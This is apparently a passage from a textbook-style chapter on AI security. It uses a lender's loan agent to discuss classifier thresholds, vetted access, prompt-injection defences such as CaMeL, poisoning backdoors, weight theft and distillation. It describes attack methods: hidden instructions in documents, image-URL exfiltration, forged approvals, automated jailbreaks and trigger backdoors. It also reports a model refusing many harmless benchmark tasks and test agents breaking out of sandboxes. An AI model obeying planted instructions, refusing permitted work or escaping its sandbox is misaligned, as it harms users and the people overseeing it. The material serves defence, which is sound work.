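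If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag, reviewing a day's flags takes about 425 hours, which requires 53 people working eight-hour shifts. Each reviewer sees about 53 harmless cases for every harmful one and may well start dismissing flags out of habit. A service can shorten the queue by ranking flags by score or running another automatic check, but each added step loses a few harmful cases.

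Bans need particular care because false flags accumulate over time. Suppose that 500,000 harmless users each send 20 requests a day, and that one request in 2,000 is wrongly flagged. In a month, each user gets 0.3 false flags on average. A rule that bans an account at its first flag would ban about 26 per cent of them, or 130,000 people. A rule that requires three flags would ban about 1,800. The second figure is optimistic because it assumes that false flags fall at random. In practice, the three-flag rule would mostly hit people whose work resembles the forbidden topic, such as toxicologists, who ask about toxins every day. Someone should look at the exchanges before an account is closed, and the user needs a way to appeal.

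A larger share of flags are correct when attacks are common. The lender expected hidden instructions in 500 of its 50,000 applications a year. With the same error rates, a document screener would produce 475 true flags and 25 false ones, and one employee could check them all.

A real prompt-injection detector may not reach those rates. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared several kinds of detector on different collections of prompts. The best kind changed from one collection to the next, and the results depended heavily on the threshold. They also cite research in which detectors flagged harmless text because it contained words such as "ignore". A detector could likewise flag a bank statement that tells readers to disregard an earlier one. At a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, the lender would have 990 false flags a year, twice as many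 as true ones. The lender should measure the rate on its own past documents before relying on a supplier's figure.

### Choosing the threshold

Developers often set a classifier's threshold by deciding how many false positives they can tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues ran several of their classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and set each threshold so that 0.1 per cent of the conversations exceeded it. The threshold then determines the share of attacks each classifier catches.

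The alternative is to start from costs. Let p be the probability that an exchange is harmful, h the damage if a harmful one gets through, and c the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is worthwhile when p × h is greater than (1 − p) × c, which means when

p > c / (c + h)

If allowing a harmful request does 10,000 times as much damage as refusing an innocent one, the system should block any request with more than about a 0.01 per cent chance of being harmful. Nearly all the blocked requests will be innocent. Closing an account harms an innocent user much more than refusing one request does, so a ban needs a higher threshold than a block.

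Anthropic made a choice of this kind for Claude Fable 5, which it released publicly in June 2026. The choice is difficult because much of cybersecurity is dual-use, meaning that attackers and defenders do the same things. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
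| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts), writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from false positives |

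Because the classifier can't judge every request correctly, Anthropic set it to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests the "safety margin". A jailbreak that only slightly misleads the classifier then tends to let through one of these requests rather than a dangerous one. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When the classifier blocks a request, a weaker model (at that time Claude Opus 4.8) answers instead, so a false positive is less disruptive for the user.

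Cautious screening still hinders legitimate users. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after a suspension in June, it added a classifier that it says flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. This affects defenders most because they need to find a flaw before they can repair it.

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also produces more false positives. A better classifier can reduce the false positives without letting more attacks through. Anthropic tried to build one for biology, where Fable 5 had at first blocked almost every question. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company rewrote the constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85 per cent. Anthropic says the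 new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from distinguishing harmful requests more accurately and how much from being more lenient. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, which rules the model out for most professional drug research.

### Access for vetted users

A penetration tester and an attacker may send the same request. A classifier cannot tell them apart from the request alone, so developers have begun to check who is asking. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (June 2026) described how both companies were converging on selective access, which lets them help decide which defenders get the strongest tools.

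In October, Anthropic reorganised its scheme into three tiers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Defense Access covers work such as investigating incidents and analysing malware, and the lender's security team could apply for it. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and simulated attacks, and individual researchers can't currently get it. Specialized Access allows a small group of organisations to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic and the US government review each applicant together.

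Anthropic tested the access tiers with Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage cyber operations, five attempts each. Without special access, the classifiers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The restrictions evidently loosen from tier to tier. But the test consisted of attack operations, which Defense Access isn't meant to permit, so it provides little evidence of how often a defender's ordinary work is still blocked.

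OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also screens in two steps. Cunningham and colleagues, drawing on OpenAI's 2025 documents, report that a fast classifier first checks only the topic, for instance whether the text is about biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute then examines the text the first one passes on. Anthropic's probe checks for harmful exchanges from the start. Filtering by topic takes more compute because harmless text, such as biology homework, also goes to the second classifier, but an attacker has to disguise the subject as well as the intention to get past the filter.

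OpenAI's tiers for vetted users resemble Anthropic's. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported that OpenAI divided its Daybreak programme into Blue and Red tiers in August 2026. Blue is for defenders, and Red is for authorised work such as penetration testing and writing exploits. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework, up from "High" for the previous model.

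Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the public Fable 5.1 and the restricted Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Someone who fully jailbreaks Fable 5.1 could therefore gain Mythos 5.1's capabilities. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber separately from its public model, so an attacker can't reach it by jailbreaking the public model, although that model also has considerable cyber skills.

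Vetting makes approved users' accounts a target, because a criminal who steals an approved user's password gets the same access. OpenAI has added identity and account security requirements, and Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that high-risk tools work only from approved network addresses. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers, who can download open models and remove the safeguards. This objection weakens as the gap in capability between restricted and open models grows.

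### Monitoring across requests and accounts

In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack had got past both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. AISI doubts that better classifiers alone can stop such attacks, and recommends monitoring many interactions together.

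An automated search leaves a record of flagged queries even if its final prompt looks harmless. AISI's attack took hundreds of thousands of queries, which AISI ran on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. AISI says repeated flags would probably have gotten a normal account banned.

An account's flag rate is much stronger evidence of misuse than a single flag. At a flag rate of 0.05 per cent, a harmless user who sends 600 requests a month would trigger an average of 0.3 flags. An account with the same number of requests and a flag rate of 5 per cent would have 30. Cunningham and colleagues used this 5 per cent cut-off to identify genuine red-teamers among the people who had signed up for their programme. An attacker can respond by spreading queries over many accounts, so the monitoring also has to link accounts, for example by payment details or near-identical prompts.

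None of this is possible if the developer deletes each exchange immediately. Anthropic introduced 30-day data retention with Fable 5 for this reason. Many business customers objected, especially in regulated industries, because the stored data might include payslips or privileged legal documents. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise that the company worked out with more than 100 customers, including large US banks, and planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026. The data stays in the customer's cloud account. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of it for serious misuse and stolen credentials, and send any flags to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read them. This protects confidentiality, but the warning goes to the customer even when the customer's own staff are responsible for the misuse.

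The lender can apply the same idea to its applicants. The broker with a hundred versions of a hidden instruction had an 87 per cent chance of at least one success. Suppose that the lender's document screener flags and blocks half of the hidden instructions, and that staff check all of a broker's applications by hand after two flags. On average, the broker then gets two versions past the screener. Each has a 2 per cent chance of success, so the chance that at least one works falls to about 4 per cent. This assumes that the versions which fool the agent are no better than the rest at avoiding the screener. A broker who could see which documents were flagged would soon find versions that do both, so the lender should not reveal a flag through a faster refusal or a differently worded letter.

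## Limiting what a manipulated agent can do

Suppose an applicant hides instructions in a bank statement, the document screener misses them, and the lender's agent obeys. The damage then depends on what the agent can access. The hidden text can make the agent leak data only if the agent reads text from outsiders, can open private files, and can send data out. An agent that meets all three conditions could email another applicant's file to a stranger. To falsify a record, the agent only needs to read outsiders' text and be able to write to the application record. It could then enter an income of 3,100 euros instead of 2,100.

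The lender can't stop its agent from reading applicants' documents, since that is the agent's job, so it has to restrict the files and tools the agent can use. Some of the ways data can leave the system are easy to overlook. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, the instructions could make Copilot put internal data into the web address of an image, and loading the image sent the data to the outsider. The employee didn't have to click anything, and Copilot didn't need a tool for sending email. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected.

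### Filters, permissions and approvals

A detection filter is the least strict safeguard, because it removes suspicious text but leaves the agent's powers unchanged. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against injections that a language model rewrote over six rounds, using only the number of successes as feedback. In tests on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the filter PIGuard stopped every injection in the standard test, but the rewritten ones succeeded 28 per cent of the time. PIGuard also reduced the agent's success on ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half, because it removed harmless text.

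The filter did worst when the user let the document determine the action, as in "do all the tasks on my to-do list". Attacks on these requests succeeded 54 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent when the user specified the action and every detail. A loan officer should therefore ask the agent to record the monthly income rather than to do whatever the file requires.

Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its current task needs. While it works on one application, the lender's agent could open only that applicant's documents, write only to the income and debt fields, and send nothing. Hidden text then couldn't make the agent leak another applicant's file, even if the agent obeyed it. *Progent* (2025) describes a program that enforces such limits by checking each tool call before it runs. A language model writes some of the rules for each task and updates them as the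 agent works, so an attacker could try to influence the rules.

Strict rules also block legitimate work. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports a small test on simulated banking tasks in which an allowlist, a fixed list of permitted actions, blocked a genuine first payment to a new payee, and task completion fell from 100 to 80 per cent. Both models resisted the attacks without the allowlist, so it did not measurably improve security in this test.

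A sandbox is a closed environment that limits the agent's access to the surrounding computer. *Prompt Injection Defense in 2026*, by HOL, which makes monitoring software for agents, points out that a sandbox doesn't protect outside systems that the agent has permission to change. Sandboxes can also fail. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents in their security tests had broken into real organisations' systems. The lender should therefore check from inside the sandbox whether the agent can reach the internet or other applicants' files.

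With human approval, the agent can propose an action, but only a person can release it. If a loan officer spends a minute approving each recorded income, 50,000 applications a year take about 830 hours. About 99 in 100 applications contain no hidden instructions, so the officer will soon expect every figure to be right. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, warn of this approval fatigue and add that an attacker can also target the person's judgement. The approval screen should show the payslip next to the figure, because hidden text can also distort the agent's summary. The lender could require approval only when the payslip decides the outcome.

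### A plan made before the agent reads the file

A stricter design fixes the possible actions before any outsider's text can influence them. In 2023, Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, proposed dividing the agent's work between two models. A privileged model receives only the user's request and plans the actions, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the documents.

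This protects the choice of actions but not the data they use. If the plan includes sending an email, hidden text can still change the address. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) therefore adds a program outside both models that tracks where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works, and the same steps can be applied to the lender.

Suppose a loan officer types, "Record the monthly income for application 5120 and ask the employer to confirm it."

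1. The privileged model turns this request into a short program, without seeing the applicant's documents:

```
docs    = read_documents(5120)
income  = extract(docs, "monthly income")
address = extract(docs, "employer's email address")
write_record(5120, "stated income", income)
send_email(address, "Please confirm this salary: " + income)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It labels the documents with their source (the applicant) and with who may read them (the lender's staff).
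3. For the two "extract" lines, the interpreter calls the quarantined model. The income and address that come back inherit the documents' labels.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the lender's policy. In this example, the policy lets a figure from an uploaded document go into the "stated income" field. It lets salary enquiries go only to addresses in the lender's own directory of employers.

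The hidden text might contain an instruction to email another applicant's file to a stranger. The quarantined model reads the instruction but has no tools to carry it out, and the program has no such step, so the email isn't sent.

The text might instead replace the employer's address with that of an accomplice who will confirm a false salary. The quarantined model may well return the accomplice's address. At the last line, the interpreter detects that the address came from an uploaded document and blocks the email, without having to recognise an attack. It would also block an email to the employer's real address if that address came from the payslip, so the loan officer would have to look it up or approve it.

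*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, which uses similar labels. FIDES can hide a tool's output from the planning model if the output is less trustworthy than what the model has read so far.

CaMeL checks one tool call at a time, so it may not detect a missing step until the end of a long task. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program starts. Their software maps every path the program could take and checks each against rules about the order of steps, such as requiring a loan officer's approval before an acceptance letter goes out. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives that path as a counterexample and rewrites the plan. The map simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe plans.

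### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for these defences, has 97 tasks in office work, banking, team chat and travel. Testers plant injections in the material the agent reads, then count how many attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes. Narisetty and colleagues collected the results reported by the defences' own developers. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens. It stopped every attack of the kind it is designed to stop. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a later test in which Progent used hand-written rules and no attack succeeded.

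*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on newer models. The paper adapted AgentDojo so that a coordinating agent passes work to specialised agents, each protected by CaMeL.

| Model | Attacks that succeed, undefended | Attacks that succeed, CaMeL | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
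| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, but GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about half as many tasks with it. The stronger models lost fewer tasks, probably because they write better programs. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks, and this partly explains its low figures. No attacks succeeded on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so adding it prevented none and lowered the task completion rate by 13 points. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the lack of successful attacks on GPT-5.5 applies only to this benchmark's fixed attacks.

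CaMeL loses tasks mostly because it commits to a plan too early. A payslip might say that overtime pay is listed in a separate document, but if the program has no step for fetching that document, the agent can't add one. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require replanning, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a rival defence, reports that CaMeL completed none of the six, while an undefended agent completed 25.7 per cent. Li and colleagues built 60 tasks that all require replanning, and CaMeL lost much of its usefulness on them.

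The lender is in a better position than these figures suggest, because its agent does nearly the same job 50,000 times a year. A programmer can write the plan once, test it on past files, and add steps for the usual exceptions. A general assistant that has to make a new plan for each request would lose more.

### Agents that pass text to each other

The few attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues all exploited the handover between agents. In one demonstration, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A database agent retrieved the records, which contained a hidden instruction. The coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the hidden instruction and added a step that emailed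 the applicants' data to an outsider.

Every agent was running CaMeL, but the label was lost when agents passed data to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data separately and keeping the labels attached to the data. No attack succeeded after that, although the share of tasks GPT-5.5 completed fell further, from 73.2 to 66.0 per cent. If the lender used one agent to read documents and another to write letters, it would also need to send instructions and labelled data separately between them.

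### Attacks designed against the defence

Most of these results come from attacks written before the defence existed. Adaptive attacks have broken many defences that rely on prompts or on the model's training, and Narisetty and colleagues argue that defences outside the model, such as CaMeL, FIDES and Progent, need to be tested against them too. In June 2026 they tested Progent with injections that presented the harmful action as a routine step that already had approval, so that the model writing Progent's rules would allow it.

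With an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, Progent lowered the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 45.2 to 27.1 per cent. The adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6 per cent of the time. This is encouraging but weak evidence. Disguising the instruction may also have made it less persuasive to the agent, in which case the low rate partly reflects a poor attack. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which is building its own tools of this type, and they compared CaMeL and FIDES using only published reports.

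Ma and colleagues included CaMeL in their tests with rewritten injections. It was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it also caused the largest drop in completed ordinary tasks on four of the five models.

### False figures and missing labels

In the lender's example, the hidden text might instruct the quarantined model to report an income of 3,100 euros. The policy allows the interpreter to record an income taken from a payslip, so it writes the false figure into the record, and the scoring model may accept the applicant without any forbidden action taking place. CaMeL also isn't designed to prevent false text, such as a misleading summary of a document that a loan officer relies on.

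To catch the false income, the lender needs evidence that the applicant doesn't control, such as confirmation from the employer, contacted at an address in the directory. The labels still help because they show which figures come only from the applicant's documents. The lender could leave such an income out of the score until someone confirms it.

Labels can also be wrong from the start. CaMeL trusts the user's request, so if a loan officer copies a paragraph from an applicant's email into the request, any instructions in that paragraph reach the privileged model.

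A less obvious gap is that a document can influence a value without being copied into it. Suppose the program sets the review type to "standard" and changes it to "manual" if the documents mention self-employment. An applicant who omits their self-employment gets the standard review. The word "standard" came from the program, so it may keep its trusted label even though the applicant's documents determined the result. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their version of CaMeL inherits this flaw. CaMeL's developers also demonstrated two ways to leak information indirectly, one through error messages.

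### Why agents may always fall for prompt injection

All these designs try to keep outsiders' text from directing the agent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that this is the wrong approach, because legitimate work often depends on what outsiders write. Suppose a broker emails the lender that the branch manager has approved an exception to the income rule. The email may contain no instruction, but the agent should act on it only if the manager really approved the exception. If the lender blocks all such claims, the agent will also miss real approvals.

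They base their argument on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. The theory judges whether sharing information is appropriate by the norms of the setting, which depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the conditions for sharing it. An attacker can make an inappropriate action look appropriate by faking any of these, for example by forging an approval.

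The proof compares a situation in which the manager approved the exception with one in which the broker invented the approval. The two look identical to the agent, so the probability p that it acts on the email must be the same in both.

- If the approval is real, the agent wrongly refuses with probability 1 − p.
- If the approval is invented, the agent wrongly acts with probability p.

The two error rates always add up to 1. A more intelligent model can't improve on this, because the information it needs is missing.

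Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested an email assistant whose user had asked only for a summary. A second model, which had access to the assistant's system prompt, wrote emails designed to make the assistant send a reply, and revised them after each failure. The attack succeeded in 96.7 per cent of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67 per cent for the unrevised emails. The most common trick was to invent an earlier message in which the user gave permission. The emails were written to manipulate Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3 per cent of cases.

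Two injection filters could barely distinguish emails that claimed authority from neutral ones. A model trained to resist injections sent unauthorised replies to 88.2 per cent of the emails claiming authority, compared with 54 per cent for the model it was based on.

These experiments support the claim that models judge authority poorly. They are weaker evidence about enforcement outside the model, since only the assistant's own judgement could stop it from sending email. The proof also assumes that the agent can't check the claim. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the proof doesn't show such cases always exist, and they say defences are not futile. If the lender records managers' approvals in its own system, a program can look up the exception, and the two situations no longer look the same. But some claims have no record to check, and an attacker can keep inventing new ones.

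### Planning for some attacks to succeed

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as quoted by Narisetty and colleagues. In its March 2026 guidance, as HOL describes it, OpenAI compares prompt injection to social engineering, in which a con artist manipulates an employee, and recommends giving an agent limits similar to those a human employee would have in the same job. Banks, for example, limit how much a clerk can pay out alone, partly because clerks can be deceived.

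Even resistant models need such limits, because an attacker who can keep trying will usually get through. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, on coding tasks. Attackers succeeded in 4.7 per cent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten, and 63 per cent with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, a hundred would have succeeded in about 99 per cent of cases, so some cases were much harder to attack than others.

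The lender can use its threat model to decide how strict to be. It tolerates no leaks of other applicants' files, so the agent should have no access to those files while it reads an applicant's documents. It accepts losses of up to 100,000 euros a year from bad loans. If it requires independent proof of income for every loan above 10,000 euros, a manipulated payslip alone can't cost it more than that. The ten bad loans it expects each year would then cost at most 100,000 euros. A broker who reuses a successful injection could push losses above that total, so the lender should also limit how much it lends through any one broker before someone has checked the incomes.

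## Protecting training data and model weights

Limits on an agent's tools don't stop an attacker from tampering with a model before the lender starts using it, or from copying the model and running it elsewhere. Attackers usually tamper with a model through its training data. They can copy a model by stealing its weights or collecting large numbers of its answers.

### Poisoned documents and hidden triggers

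Language models learn mostly from text on the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can plant a backdoor by publishing documents that pair a trigger, such as a rare phrase, with unwanted behaviour. A loan applicant could then set off the backdoor in a lender's rented model by typing the phrase into the footer of a payslip.

Earlier experiments assumed that a poisoner controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that share would be about 155,000 documents of ordinary length, and the number would grow with the model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

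They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (here, another word for weights). In the main comparison each model read 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each consisted of a snippet of ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens, which taught the model to write gibberish after the trigger. They measured the gibberish by its perplexity:

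perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pₜ)

Here pₜ is the probability of token t given the text before it, and n is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 50 means the text is as unpredictable as random picks from 50 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text. Larger models see more clean text, but they also need fewer examples to learn, and the clean text probably does little to correct a response to a phrase that never appears in it.

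This test used a simple, fairly harmless behaviour. A backdoor that makes the lender's agent record a higher income would be more complicated, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for such behaviours or for larger models. The study also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

Souly and colleagues also ran an experiment that was closer to a real attack. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model, by training it further on a smaller set of examples. The poisoned examples taught it to answer harmful requests whenever the trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. But an attacker would have to get poisoned examples into the developer's own fine-tuning data, which is probably harder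 than publishing a web page.

### Checking the data and the finished model

A provenance record lists where each piece of training data came from, who added it and when. The lender could record the broker and loan officer for every past loan. If it later catches a broker committing fraud, it can use these records to remove all of that broker's loans and retrain the scoring model, though the records don't detect poisoned data themselves.

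Filtering removes suspicious items before training. A filter for random text would catch the gibberish documents in the experiment, but a poisoner can write fluent ones. Souly and colleagues also cite research in which a model learned to give specific responses that never appeared in its training data.

After someone has checked a file, a digital signature makes later changes detectable. The developer computes a hash, a short number that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs it with a secret key. Before loading the file, the recipient recomputes the hash and verifies the signature with the developer's public key. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the file since the developer signed it, but the file may already have contained a backdoor. The lender rents its model, so it has to rely on the developer to run this check.

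Testing a model after training is difficult because ordinary test questions don't contain the trigger. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are 8 × 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers, far too many to try. The lender's scoring model takes little compute to retrain, so the lender can instead leave out one broker's loans at a time, retrain, and score the same test applications again. If removing forty loans changes a cluster of odd applications from "accept" to "decline", someone should examine those loans. A fraudster who spreads the loans over several brokers would be harder to find.

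Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, who can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has committed to an attack. This only helps a defender with access to both, and the lender has access to neither for its language model. Its best protection against poisoning of that model is to limit the agent's tools, since those limits still apply even if a trigger works.

### Stolen weights and RAND's five levels

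Weights are files, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's screening, logs or account bans, and the developer can't recall the copy. Size provides some protection. A language model with 500 billion weights of one byte each takes up 500 gigabytes. If its servers can send out only one megabyte per second, copying it takes almost six days, which gives staff a chance to notice. The lender's scoring model may be small enough to email, so the lender has to restrict who can open the file.

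*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should withstand. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Level | Meant to withstand | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A hobbyist who tries leaked passwords |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | A criminal who attacks many companies with standard tools |
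| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | A fraud ring that bribes an administrator |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | An intelligence service with many other targets |
| SL5 | The same states' top-priority operations | An intelligence service that spends years on this one theft |

The lender is worried about a fraud ring, so its scoring model needs roughly SL3. The developer of a leading language model also has to expect attacks by states.

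Outsiders cannot easily tell which level the leading developers meet. *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, says this is "not publicly stated anywhere" and gives only an estimate. Developers' own labels can be misleading. Anthropic activated its "Safety Level 3" protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, but that level is defined in the company's own policy and is different from RAND's SL3.

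SL5 is probably not yet achievable. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is only in its first revision, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level. Verifying a claim to SL5 would also be difficult, because few testers can imitate a state that has spent years preparing an attack.

Even if model weights are secure, attackers could still obtain a developer's training methods and design knowledge. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways they could do this, and notes that a brief conversation can be enough to pass on some of this knowledge.

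### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. For each prompt, training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's answer more likely. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Distilling a model without its owner's permission is a form of model extraction. The teacher's written reasoning is especially valuable to someone copying the model because it shows the steps as well as the result.

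How many queries a copy takes depends on how much each answer reveals. Suppose the lender's scoring model were a simple weighted sum:

z = b + w₁x₁ + … + w₃₀x₃₀

If the website showed each applicant the exact score z, a fraud ring could work out the thirty weights and the constant b from 31 suitably varied applications. If the website shows only "accepted" or "declined", each answer contains at most one bit of information. Finding the 31 numbers to a precision of ten bits each then takes at least 310 applications, and in practice many more. Under its threat model, the lender tolerates a rough copy only if building it takes thousands of applications, so the lender should not show exact scores. Explanations of refusals can also reveal something about the model.

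Language-model developers face the same problem on a much larger scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). By September it had reported campaigns by seven Chinese developers. Alibaba's was the largest, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives figures for three others.

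| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | June to July |

These numbers come from Anthropic, which says it was harmed, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic says it identified the culprits from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. The NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which also covers GPT, Gemini and Grok. Some of its details look wrong. For example, it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released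 GPT-5 in August 2025. China rejects the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that the American developers have themselves been accused of training on other people's work without permission.

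### Why rate limits and account checks fall short

The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February averaged about 670 exchanges per account in total, which an ordinary user might reach in a month. No reasonable per-account limit would have stopped them. Alibaba's campaign was more conspicuous. At its peak, it sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about one request per account every 100 seconds, day and night. With a limit of 100 requests a day, it would have needed about 30,000 accounts to keep up that rate. That is feasible, because one reseller network was already running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

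Bans have a similar weakness. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another pool. Anthropic had already described the campaign in a June letter to two US senators, counting 28.8 million exchanges from 22 April to 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). If that count and the later total of 151 million are both right, at least 122 million exchanges came after 5 June, although Anthropic may have since attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

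Some copying requires no account, because resellers save legitimate users' conversations and sell the transcripts. The developer sees only normal use by many different people, so stricter identity checks don't help.

As with automated jailbreak searches, developers therefore have to look for patterns across accounts, in this case synchronised requests and use without idle periods. The US agencies also recommend making the answers less useful to anyone trying to copy the model. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists options including limiting the depth of the reasoning and moving suspected accounts to a weaker model without telling the users.

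Secret downgrades could harm honest customers. The lender's agent sends thousands of similar requests from one account, which might look suspicious. If the developer secretly switched the agent to a weaker model, it could start misreading payslips, and nobody at the lender would know why. The lender should ask for a contract that forbids such switches, and regularly rerun a fixed set of test documents to detect any change.

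### Safeguards on published weights

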